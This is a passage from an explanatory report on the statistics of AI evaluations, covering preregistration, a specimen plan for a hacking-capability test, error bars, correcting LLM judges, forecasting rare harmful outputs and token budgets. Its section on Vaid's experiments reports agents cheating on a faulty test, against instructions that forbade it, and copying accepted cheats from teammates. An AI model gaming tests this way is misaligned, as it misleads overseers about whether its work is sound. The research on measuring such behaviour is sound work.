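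The detailed results suggest why the protocol works. In the diary task, 24 per cent of all usable combinations of model and set-up reached the 53 per cent bar. Among set-ups that had reached it on one model, 27 per cent reached it on the next. Success on one model therefore barely predicted success on another, which suggests that most of these set-ups had succeeded by chance. In the review task, the corresponding figures were 12 and 26 per cent, so a few set-ups probably did have a lasting effect.

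Many of the combinations that passed in the diary task therefore did so because the threshold was low. A conventional one-sided test on 100 pairs would require 59 per cent, which only two of the 184 usable combinations reached. Thomas and colleagues chose the lower threshold to detect a shift of about three percentage points in such a small sample.

Waiting for a newer model without registering anything would not give the same protection. Four of the six models released after the registration could still be manipulated with at least one of the 11 set-ups, and a researcher who is free to search for a set-up that works needs to find only one. With registration, the median wait for a new model was about ten days.

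A company deciding whether to release a particular model can't test the next one instead. But it can finish developing the test on its current model and register it before the new model finishes training, which gives much the same guarantee. The company must then have its tasks ready months before the launch, when staff are usually busy with other things.

### PREP-Eval, step by step

The template for the next model is designed for research that uses language models as instruments. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, offers a more general six-phase protocol for planning, registering and reporting evaluations of AI systems. One of its examples, a comparison of two face recognition systems, covers the first three phases.

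1. The evaluators state why they are running the test and what would count as success. In the example, they want to know whether a new system is significantly better than the old one, worse or no different. They turn this into measurable aims, such as error rates by race, gender and age, and list their budget, staff and likely difficulties.
2. They survey the available methods, choose one and justify the choice on grounds other than popularity. They also specify the analysis, including how they will express uncertainty.
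3. They write the project plan, circulate it for comment and register it in a repository that records the date. The plan can be public, or open only to selected outsiders if the details are sensitive.
4. They check the data, run a pilot, collect the full set of results and clean it.
5. They explore the results, carry out the planned analysis and test its assumptions.
6. They draw conclusions, review what went wrong and complete the registration with a final report that explains every departure from the plan.

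The two registrations, at the ends of phases three and six, let readers compare what the evaluators intended with what they did. Between the two, evaluators may adjust the procedure after the pilot and the analysis after a first look at the data, as long as they document the changes. Readers should treat an analysis that changed after that first look as exploratory, even if the stated reason is good.

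Carro and colleagues advise against using the protocol for purely exploratory work, for routine tests with settled methods, or when time is very short. They also leave out how to turn a result into a decision about release, because a 1 per cent error rate may be fine for sorting images but catastrophic for a self-driving car. They applied the protocol to five existing studies and one hypothetical case. These examples show how evaluators could follow the protocol, but they can't show that following it makes results more reliable.

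Psychology offers some indirect evidence. According to Vaccaro, preregistered studies there tend to report smaller effects and more null results than other studies. This may be because registration prevents false positives, but more careful researchers may also be more likely to register.

### Seventeen experiments on cheating

A set of experiments from November 2026 is an example of registration in fast-moving work on AI agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) used 17 experiments and about 20,000 agents to study whether agents pick up cheating from one another. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade tricks to get around the tests and told agents to report a task they could not complete, so passing the faulty test was a sign of cheating.

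Before each experiment, Vaid saved a protocol that fixed the design, the number of agents, the primary outcome, the comparisons and the analysis code. It also gave an expected range for each result, which makes a wrong prediction easy to spot. Because most experiments involved several comparisons, Vaid adjusted for them with Holm's method. With m comparisons, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/m, the next smallest below 0.05/(m − 1), and so on until one fails. This limits the chance of any false positive within an experiment to at most 5 per cent, and misses fewer real effects than holding every p-value to 0.05/m.

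Vaid's main finding hardly depends on fixing the test in advance, because the difference was so large. Of the agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Fixing the test in advance matters more for smaller differences. In networks of 256 agents, cheating reached 34 per cent when the links between agents were random and 26 per cent when they were clustered. A researcher could have presented that difference as a finding, but Vaid reports that the design had little power to detect it.

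Registration left Vaid free to follow up surprises. In the first experiment, 7 per cent of agents working alone cheated. In the second, 33 per cent of agents in teams cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy. Vaid suspected that the cause was a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and tested this in the third experiment. Agents working alone with that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, compared with four of 68 for agents in teams without it.

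Vaid also revised the program that detected cheating after the first experiment. Only 78 per cent of the submissions it flagged in that experiment were really cheats, compared with more than 99 per cent in the next six. In every experiment, language models checked the flagged submissions without knowing which condition they came from. The revised detector was better, but without dated protocols nobody could rule out that Vaid had tried several detectors and kept the one that gave the clearest result.

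Outsiders can't yet rule it out here either, because Vaid plans to release the protocols only when the article is published. The experiments are prespecified, but until then readers have to take the dates on trust. Vaid planned the pooled analysis after running the experiments, and treats the separate tests as the confirmatory results.

### A specimen plan

For a capability test, a plan can fit on a page. The one below is for the hacking example, with invented figures.

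| Part of the plan | What the company writes down |
|---|---|
| Question | Can the new model, in a version without refusals, break into realistic computer systems often enough to need stronger safeguards? |
| Tasks | 40 unpublished tasks, drawn at random from a pool of 100 that security professionals have reviewed. Another 20 from the pool are for practice. |
| Search budget | Up to ten combinations of prompt and scaffold, five working days and $20,000 of computing, all on the practice tasks. The combination with the highest average goes into the main test. |
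| Outcome variable | The average success rate over the 40 tasks, with five attempts at each and four hours per attempt. |
| Exclusions | An attempt doesn't count if the sandbox breaks down. An engineer who can't see whether the attempt succeeded decides this from the logs, and the team repeats it. Refusals count as failures, and the team reports how many there were. |
| Stopping rule | The test ends after 200 valid attempts. Nobody sees the score earlier or adds attempts later. |
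| Decision rule | At 50 per cent or more, the company delays the release until the safeguards are ready. From 40 to 50 per cent, outside experts test the model for two more weeks. Below 40 per cent, hacking is no obstacle to release. |
| Departures | The team logs each change with its date and reason, and publishes the log with the result. |

The search budget deals with the best-of-ten problem. The winning combination's practice score will probably be too high because it was chosen as the highest of ten, but the company bases its decision on the combination's score on 40 tasks that were not used to select it. The company also reports the other nine practice scores so that readers can see whether the winner was far ahead.

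Exclusions need a rule because they make it easy to shift a score. If the model succeeds in 104 of 200 attempts, it scores 52 per cent. Discarding ten of the successes as "technical faults" lowers the score to 94 out of 190, or 49.5 per cent. With the lower score, the company only has to arrange two more weeks of outside testing, instead of delaying the release until the safeguards are ready. Someone who decides whether to exclude an attempt without knowing its outcome can't aim for the lower score.

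Fixing the stopping rule in advance prevents a subtler form of selection, in which researchers use the results so far to decide when to stop. Researchers who check their data at five evenly spaced points, and stop as soon as a difference is significant at the 5 per cent level, have about a 14 per cent chance of a false positive. Deciding when to stop in this way can also move a score across a threshold. A team that hopes to stay below 50 per cent may run another 50 attempts if the score is 51 per cent after 150, but stop there if it is 49 per cent.

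### When evaluators need to adapt

People who test models for dangerous abilities have good reason to be wary of a fixed plan. They want to measure a model's best performance, and they learn how to get it by working with the model. If they had to choose a prompt before the model existed, they would probably choose a poor one and underestimate the danger.

The specimen plan therefore fixes how testers search for a prompt instead of fixing the prompt itself. Testers can try whatever they like on the practice tasks until the budget runs out, and a rule set in advance picks the winner. Vaccaro's template allows similar flexibility through rules such as switching to harder questions if accuracy in a pilot is above 90 per cent. Readers can see how hard the testers tried, although a budget that is too small will still miss abilities that a determined attacker could bring out.

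The plan also shouldn't prevent a company from acting on evidence found outside it. If an engineer gets the model to break into a well-defended system a week after the official test, that one verified success shows that the model can do it, however many other attempts failed. Selective reporting undermines claims about averages, or about what a model can't do, much more, because those claims also depend on the unreported attempts. A sensible decision rule would let the company use unplanned evidence to add safeguards but never to remove them.

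Exploration also reveals dangers that nobody thought to test for. Vaccaro accepts this and asks only that researchers label such findings as exploratory and confirm them in a new, registered study. With AI models, that may take a few days if there are fresh tasks to run, whereas in medicine it could mean another trial lasting years. If the danger is serious, the company can take precautions in the meantime.

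Most of the work on a plan doesn't require the finished model, which weakens the more practical objection that there is too little time before a release. A company that tests every new model for hacking can write the plan once, revise it between releases and register each revision before the next model is ready.

### When developers can see the test

A test fixed in advance can be contaminated if developers can see the questions. Singh and colleagues showed how large the effect can be by training a model on varying amounts of data from Chatbot Arena. As the share of Arena data in the training rose from zero to 70 per cent, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark based on similar questions, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, while its performance on other tasks hardly improved. Arena replied that the result does not carry over to its live leaderboard, because ArenaHard is a fixed set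 of 500 questions graded by a language model. That may be so, but most preregistered tests would also use a fixed set of questions, so the result is still relevant to them.

Evaluators can commit to a test without revealing it. They publish the rules along with a hash of the task file, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents. Anyone who later receives the file can recalculate the code, which won't match if the evaluators have changed even one character. After they finish using the tasks, the evaluators can publish them and draw new ones from the same pool.

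Because the public can't check hidden tasks, a government institute or another third party could inspect them in confidence. But the tasks may still leak during the test if the model runs on its developer's computers, because the developer then receives every prompt. Singh and colleagues found that entering three variants on Chatbot Arena instead of one raised the share of prompts they collected from 5.9 to 19.4 per cent. To prevent leaks, the evaluators need either a copy of the model on their own machines or the developer's agreement not to keep the prompts.

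## How certain is a score?

The specimen plan for the hacking test delays a release if the model scores 50 per cent or more on 40 tasks. If the company had drawn a different 40 tasks from its pool, the same model would probably have scored a few points higher or lower. Fixing the plan in advance stops people from exploiting this variation but doesn't remove it, so the company also needs to know how far off the score could be. Bean and colleagues found that few benchmark developers estimate this uncertainty.

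### Questions as a sample

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out the basic statistics for language model evaluations. Miller, who works at Anthropic, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set that its writers could have asked, and aims to estimate the model's average score on that larger set.

Suppose the model answers a proportion p of the larger set correctly. A single answer, scored 1 or 0, then has a variance of p(1 − p). Averaging n independent answers divides the variance by n, and the standard error is the square root of the result:

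SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a score of 70 per cent on 200 questions, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or 3.2 percentage points. The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 6 points, either side of the score, from 64 to 76 per cent.

The questions in many tests are not independent, however. A reading test may have several questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage will get most of them wrong. If the 200 questions come in 40 groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5 between answers in the same group, the variance is 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3 times as large. The standard error rises to 5.6 points and the interval to about ±11, the same as for a test of 67 independent questions.

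Miller found an even larger effect in real data. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error was 1.34 points when the calculation accounted for questions sharing a passage and 0.44 when it didn't.

Repeated attempts at one task form a group too. In the specimen plan, the model makes five attempts at each of 40 tasks. Suppose its chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across tasks. The variance of a single result is then 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from differences between tasks and 1/6 from luck within a task. Five attempts reduce only the second part, so the standard error is

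√((1/12 + 1/6 ÷ 5) / 40)

or 5.4 points. A score of 52 per cent has an interval from about 41 to 63. Even with unlimited attempts at the same 40 tasks, the margin would shrink only from 10.6 points to 8.9, so the company would learn more by adding tasks.

Evaluators can also reduce the effect of luck on a score by lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls the randomness of its output. Miller advises against this because it changes the behaviour under test and can increase the variation between questions.

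### Comparing two models

Two models usually do poorly on many of the same questions. Comparing their answers question by question removes this shared variation, which comparing their average scores leaves in.

Suppose model A gets 70 per cent of 200 questions right and model B gets 76 per cent. Treating the scores as independent gives a difference of 6 points with an interval from −3 to +15, so B may be no better. Now suppose the models are both right or both wrong on 172 questions, B alone is right on 20 and A alone is right on 8. The variance of the difference on each question is then 28/200 − 0.06², or 0.136, and the standard error is √(0.136 / 200), or 2.6 points. The interval now runs from about 1 to 11 points, which is evidence that B is better. Evaluators can't calculate this from published averages alone, because they need each model's result on every question.

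The same variance determines how many questions a comparison needs. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference δ at the 5 per cent level, the number is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

where V is the variance of the difference on each question. In Miller's example, V is 1/9 and detecting a difference of 3 points takes about 969 questions. That assumes evaluators have removed the luck in individual answers, for instance by using the probability that the model assigns to each option in a multiple-choice test. If each model instead answers every question once, V is 4/9 under Miller's other assumptions, and the test needs about 3,900 questions. Halving the difference to be detected quadruples either number.

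Small tests can detect only large differences. Miller calculates that the smallest difference a test can reliably detect is 13.2 points if it has 198 questions and one answer to each. Ten answers to each question would lower this minimum to 7.5 points.

### When the test is small

Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), which states that averages of many independent results roughly follow a bell-shaped normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how well this works with few results by simulating 80,000 small tests with known true success rates. With 100 questions, the intervals should have contained the true rate 95 per cent of the time but did so only 92.5 per cent.

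With 20 questions, the formula can give nonsense. For 19 correct answers, the interval runs from 85 to 105 per cent. For 20, it is exactly 100 per cent, which would mean the model could never fail. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which contains every possible true rate within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error calculated from that true rate. It gives 76 to 99 per cent for 19 correct answers and 84 to 100 for 20. They also recommend Bayesian intervals, which start from a stated range of plausible success rates and update it with the results.

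*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports further simulations of tests with 15 to 100 items. Arawjo also favoured the Wilson interval for a single right-or-wrong score, and strongly warned against the bootstrap, a popular method that redraws the results at random many times to see how much the average varies, because its intervals were too narrow in nearly every setting. For comparing two models on the same questions, Arawjo found an older formula by Bonett and Price more reliable in the worst cases than the Bayesian method Bowyer and colleagues had used.

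These corrections are worth making because they take almost no effort, but ignoring the groups in DROP causes a much larger error. It makes the interval a third as wide as it should be, whereas the error that Bowyer and colleagues found makes the interval about 9 per cent too narrow for a test of 100 questions.

### Sharing information between tests

Tests of AI agents can cost hundreds of dollars per task, so a category of tasks may have fewer than 20 results. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) presented a method from the UK AI Security Institute for such small samples. They argue that Miller's method of adding error bars is a good start but needs more data than these tests provide.

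HiBayES uses hierarchical models, which group attempts by task, tasks by category and categories within the whole evaluation. Each category has its own success rate, but the statistical model treats these rates as draws from a common distribution, so results in one category inform the estimates for the others. Suppose an AI model solves all five of its network tasks but only about half the tasks in other categories. If the other categories count as much as ten extra network tasks with five successes, the estimate for network tasks is (5 + 5) / (5 + 10), or 67 per cent instead of 100.

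This keeps evaluators from reading too much into five results. It can also hide a real danger, because a model that is exceptionally good at one kind of attack will look more ordinary until evaluators have run more tasks of that kind.

Luettgau and colleagues demonstrate HiBayES on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which got 47 per cent of 1,257 coding questions right and 84 per cent of 6,768 reasoning questions. Averaging all the answers gives 78 per cent, mainly because there were more reasoning questions. HiBayES puts overall performance about midway between the two categories, with a wide interval that reflects how much they differ. Averaging the two category scores would also give a midpoint, so the interval is the more useful part.

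Bayesian methods require a prior, the range of values the analyst considers plausible before seeing the data. Critics object that this choice is subjective. Luettgau and colleagues reply that analysts state the prior openly and others can challenge it. This reply is more convincing if analysts also fix the prior before the test.

In February 2026, NIST published guidance on a related family of methods, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is its performance on all similar questions. In the hacking example, the margin of 10.6 points is for generalized accuracy. The margin for benchmark accuracy on those 40 tasks is 5.7 points, because only the luck within each task counts. The company needs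 the wider margin, because attackers won't limit themselves to its 40 tasks.

Keller and colleagues used generalized linear mixed models to analyse the results of 22 leading language models on three benchmarks. This method estimates each language model's ability and each question's difficulty together. According to NIST's summary of the guidance, *New Report*, it often gives narrower intervals than simple averages but requires more assumptions about the data. Analysts can check some of these assumptions, which may also expose faulty questions.

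The method also separates variation between answers to the same question from variation between questions. On two sets of reasoning problems, the language models averaged about 83 per cent. Their answers to any one question were more consistent on word problems about tables than on problems about logical validity, but their performance varied more from question to question. Adding questions would therefore reduce uncertainty more on the table problems, and repeating each question would help more on the logic problems.

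### Behaviour too rare to see

If a model never misbehaves in 300 trials, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero. A better approach is to find the highest failure rate that could plausibly have produced no failures. With a failure rate of p, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent for 300 trials gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1 per cent. This is the 95 per cent upper bound, and for large n it is close to 3/n.

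A failure rate of 1 per cent would mean 10,000 failures in a million uses. To bound the rate at 1 in 10,000, evaluators need about 30,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in those trials would raise the bound to about 1.6 in 10,000. The trials must also be independent. If the 300 trials are ten repeats of 30 prompts, and the model responds to each prompt in much the same way every time, they count as little more than 30 trials and the bound is closer to 10 per cent.

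In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to get more information from trials that produced no harmful answers. After such trials, a prompt may still have, say, a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer on the next try. They call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. Evaluators can calculate it for a particular harmful answer without waiting for that answer to appear, because a language model assigns a probability to each successive piece of text.

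They then look at how the worst prompts get worse as the number of prompts grows. If p(n) is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, they assume that for large n

ln(1 / p(n)) = C × n^(−k)

and estimate C and k from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test. Suppose one prompt in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million chance of producing the harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1-in-10,000 chance. Written as powers of ten, these are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so the exponent shrinks by a third when n grows tenfold. Continuing the pattern, the worst prompt in 10,000 would have about 1 chance in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about 1 in 60.

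Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts against much larger sets of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast risk for 90,000, their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. Across all their settings for the worst prompt, 72 per cent of forecasts were that close and 34 per cent were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of the worst ten, gave forecasts that were too low 72 per cent of the time.

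These forecasts assume that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts users will send, and that the ten worst follow the pattern of the extreme tail. Neither assumption is reliable when attackers change their prompts in response to the model. The experiments also extended forecasts by at most a factor of 1,000, while forecasting from a test of 1,000 prompts to a billion uses requires a factor of a million. The method can alert a company to a problem that did not appear in its trials, but a low forecast is weak evidence of safety.

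### When the grader makes mistakes

The calculations so far assume that every answer has the right score. When a language model does the grading, this is often false, and grading more answers doesn't fix it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a grader by its sensitivity, the share of correct answers it accepts, and its specificity, the share of wrong answers it rejects. If the true success rate is θ, the grader will report on average

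p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Suppose the sensitivity is 0.9 and the specificity 0.7. A model that is right half the time gets a score of 0.45 + 0.15, or 60 per cent. A model that is right 95 per cent of the time gets only 87. This grader therefore flatters weak models and penalises strong ones. Solving the equation for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

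The correction turns a score of 60 per cent into 0.3 / 0.6, or 50 per cent, which is the true value. Evaluators estimate the sensitivity and specificity by having people grade a sample of the same answers, and Lee and colleagues include the uncertainty of these estimates in the interval. If people grade 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, the margin in this example is about ±9 points, however many answers the language model grades. Using only human grades for a random sample of 200 answers would give a margin of ±7 points, so here the corrected score is less precise than one that ignores the automated grader.

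Prediction-powered inference uses the same human grades more efficiently. It starts with the average human grade on the sample, then adjusts it using the difference between the automated grader's average on all the answers and its average on that sample. Suppose people accept 52 per cent of the sample, while the automated grader accepts 63 per cent of the sample and 60 per cent of all the answers. The sample was probably a little too easy, so the estimate moves down from 52. How far it moves depends on how closely the automated grades track the human ones. Here it falls by about 2 points, to 50 per cent, and the margin shrinks to about ±5.5, using a formula from Arawjo.

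Arawjo's simulations show that the correction is needed even when the grader agrees well with people, which is when many researchers skip it. On rating scales, the risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist was highest at agreement scores of 0.8 to 0.9, which researchers conventionally call "almost perfect". A likely reason is that an accurate grader adds little random noise, so even a small bias, such as one towards longer answers, shows up as a statistically significant difference.

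Corrections can also fail, particularly when they rest on few human labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports corrected rates below zero when specificity was estimated from three human labels. Comparisons between models are especially unreliable if evaluators measure the grader's accuracy on one model's answers and apply it to another's. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured graders by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is zero for a grader no better than chance and one for a perfect grader. On biology questions, one grader scored 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 and 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5. In Fiedler's case study, sharing the calibration between models led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. Evaluators should therefore have people grade some answers from each model they compare.

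### Failing to find a difference

Suppose a company modifies a model and wants to show that its performance hasn't changed. The old version scores 70 per cent on 200 questions and the new one 71, and they disagree on 14 per cent of the questions. The difference isn't statistically significant, but its 90 per cent interval runs from −3.4 to +5.4 points, so the new version could be several points better or worse. A smaller test would have made a non-significant result even more likely.

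An equivalence test assumes that the two versions differ by an amount that matters unless the data show otherwise. The company first chooses a margin, the largest difference it would consider unimportant. It then runs two one-sided tests, one of whether the new version could be worse by at least the margin and one of whether it could be better by at least that much. If it can reject both possibilities at the 5 per cent level, it can treat the versions as equivalent for its purposes. This is the same as requiring the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference to lie within the margin. The versions in the example fail this test with a margin of 2 points.

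Compression makes a language model cheaper to run by storing its parameters less precisely, and developers often describe the compressed model as nearly as good as the original. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) calculated how many questions a test needs to show that the two versions' accuracies differ by less than a chosen margin. If the versions have the same true accuracy but disagree on 14 per cent of questions, a test needs 962 questions to have an 80 per cent chance of showing equivalence within 3 points, 2,164 for 2 points and 8,656 for 1 point. It needs more if their true accuracies differ. Singh also audited 16 published claims of equivalence and found that none had stated a numerical margin in advance.

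A margin needs a practical justification. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used 5 points when comparing eight top-scoring models, because the gap between them and the next group was 30 to 48 points. Researchers can also report the smallest margin their data would support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) treats such a figure only as an upper limit on the difference. That reading is safer, because researchers who choose a margin after seeing the results can always make it wide enough to pass.

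HiBayES uses a looser rule, which treats two models as equivalent if the interval for one lies entirely inside the interval for the other. Under this rule, testing a model on fewer tasks can make it more likely to count as equivalent, because its interval is wider. A model that solves 5 of 10 tasks has an interval from about 24 to 76 per cent, which contains the whole interval for a model that solves 600 of 1,000. The rule treats these two models as equivalent, even though the first model's true success rate could be 30 points lower than the second's.

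### What no error bar covers

An error bar shows how much a score would vary if evaluators repeated the test with new questions or new attempts. It doesn't cover mistakes that every repeat would share. Singh found one in the program that extracts the final answer from a model's response. Changing that program moved a model's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, from 23.2 to 56.6 per cent, though the model's output stayed the same. Evaluators can look for such errors by changing the extraction program, the scaffold or the answer format and reporting how much the score changes.

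Evaluators can't tell from the margin of error whether the tasks measure the right ability. If a model scored 95 per cent on a quiz of 10,000 questions about security terms, the margin would be less than half a point, but the model's chance of breaking into a real system could still be almost anything.

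## When does a low score show that a model lacks an ability?

Suppose the model in the hacking example scores 20 per cent. Under the specimen plan, any score below 40 per cent means that hacking is no obstacle to release. The company is then assuming more than that the model failed most of these attempts. It is assuming that the model can't reliably break into systems like these, and that inference needs three premises:

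1. The model failed at the tasks.
2. The evaluators tried hard enough to get it to succeed.
3. The model was trying to succeed.

A low score probably shows that a model lacks an ability if three premises hold. The first is that nothing except the model caused the failures, which evaluators need logs to show. The second is that a better set-up or a larger budget would not have raised the score much, which also requires evidence. The third is that the model was trying, which requires evidence of why it answered as it did, and a score can't provide that.

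Evaluators don't need to make assumptions about a model's effort or motive to interpret a success. One verified break-in shows that a model can break into a system, as long as it didn't rely on a memorised solution.

### Failures with other causes

Refusals are the most familiar cause of misleading failures. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026, its safeguards blocked some prompts in ordinary benchmarks. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, evaluators who used the model through its API got a refusal instead of an answer. They could count the task as a failure, which understated the model's abilities, or let the older Claude Opus 4.8 answer instead, which made the score reflect two models' abilities.

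Faulty software can also make a model score low. In a biology exercise, expert teams used Claude Mythos 5.2 to write research plans, and no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's admission that the teams had significant operational problems, which came from the product and its tools, not necessarily the model. The low scores are therefore weaker evidence of the model's limits than they first appear.

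Sometimes a model fails too few tasks for its score to show what it can't do. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that every public model METR had tested had failed. METR said it could not use these tasks to put an upper bound on the model's abilities. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects of several weeks, based partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

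METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly from information supplied by Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with an employee. It also ran a few tests of its own during ten working days of access. METR judged Claude Mythos 5.2 unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully, but it called this view uncertain and based it partly on what Anthropic had told it. These judgements are reasonable, but unlike a failed test, they depend on the developer's candour.

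### What counts as trying hard enough

Better prompts and tools can raise a model's score. For example, a model that can run its own code can test an attack and correct it if it fails, but without that tool, its first attempt has to work.

Evaluators can also train the model further on worked examples, which may bring out knowledge it seldom uses. If the model then succeeds, the result is harder to interpret, because the training may have taught the ability instead of revealing it. For a safety decision, this distinction matters less than whether other people could do the same training. Anyone with enough computing power can train a downloadable model, but outsiders can do much less to train a model that runs only on its developer's computers.

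Nobody can try every prompt, tool and training method. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, set a more realistic aim in an early 2025 call for proposals, which asked for evaluations that establish reliable upper bounds on performance "within available budgets". A claim that a model lacks an ability should therefore name a budget, as in "this model can't do the task for less than $1,000 of computing".

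### From 2.5 million tokens to 50 million

The computing budget is the easiest kind of effort to measure. Evaluators count it in tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model reads and writes. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has run the same models with small and large budgets to see how much the budget alone changes the results.

AISI allowed models only 2.5 million tokens per task in its regular tracking of hacking skill. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, defends the limit as a way to keep results comparable over time, but acknowledges that the results understate what leading models can do. Without the limit, models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate their time horizons.

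In July, AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated how much a small token budget understates a model's ability. At the current frontier, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated time horizon, at an 80 per cent success rate, from roughly two hours to 14 hours. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours.

The 14-hour figure is unreliable, because the longest task in the suite in May took an estimated 12 hours and only six tasks took eight hours or more. The evidence that models solve more tasks with more tokens is much stronger. Models solved about 8 per cent of the tasks only when they had more than 10 million tokens, so an evaluator with a smaller token budget would have recorded that the models could not do those tasks.

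The token budget also affected the apparent speed of progress. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated, using the small budget, that horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If that trend were 60 per cent steeper, horizons would double every 2.9 months.

Small token budgets distort the results because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI compared the time each task takes a person with the fewest tokens any model had used to solve it, using 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from METR. A task ten times as long needed roughly five to ten times as many tokens. Minute-long tasks took thousands of tokens and hour-long tasks took millions, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, would take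 an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a failure at 2.5 million would be almost no evidence of whether a model could complete it with a larger budget.

### Where more tokens help

Larger budgets help more on some tests than on others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models much larger budgets than usual on five benchmarks. When a model's record of its work grew too long, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary so the model could continue. Each model could also submit many answers to the same task, and got credit if any was right.

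| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| *Humanity's Last Exam* (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (work at a computer's command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
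| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains on the first two benchmarks varied greatly between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. The gains on the software benchmarks were small partly because their usual token budgets are already large. On HealthBench, by contrast, even a budget hundreds of times larger than usual made almost no difference. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code, and help little when it gets weak feedback or none.

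On *Humanity's Last Exam*, letting models resubmit answers raised scores by 25.2 points with feedback on whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points without it. Some of the gain with feedback may come from guessing until an answer is accepted. Such feedback is realistic for hacking, because an intruder can see whether a break-in has worked, but a patient asking for medical advice usually can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. Evaluators should give a model the feedback it would have in the situation that worries them.

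Studies differ on whether performance eventually levels off. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that returns diminish and that performance plateaus in every period of model releases it examines. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports no plateau on simulated network attacks with budgets of up to 100 million tokens. Both can be right, since the tasks differ. Returns also diminish on AISI's hacking tasks, where each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of points but requires twice as large an increase as the last.

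### Why a curve is better than a score

Suppose two models both score 30 per cent on the hacking test with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each doubling of the budget adds half a point to model A's score and five points to model B's. At 50 million tokens, which is 4.3 doublings more, A scores 32 per cent and B scores 52. Under the specimen plan, the company would delay the release of B but not of A, and a single test at 2.5 million tokens would not have shown the difference between them.

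Plotting performance against budget shows whether a model stopped improving or ran out of tokens. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the final score is only a lower bound on the model's ability. A safety team can also use the curve to consider different attackers, from a teenager with $20 to a government with $20 million. When prices fall, the team can work out from the curve what the same money now buys, without rerunning the test.

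McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing generations of models over a wide range of budgets, using the same limits for each generation. They found that newer models generally gained more from large budgets, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. A comparison at one small budget would miss much of that progress.

### Deciding when to stop

Evaluators have to decide how long each attempt may run and how many attempts to make. For the length of an attempt, McFadyen and colleagues measure how fast the score is still rising at the end:

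g = (score at full budget − score at half the budget) / log₁₀ 2

This measure is the number of percentage points a model's score would gain from a tenfold increase in budget if it kept improving at its current rate. A value below 1 counts as a plateau. By this rule, all ten models examined on AISI's hacking tasks were still improving at a budget of 50 million tokens.

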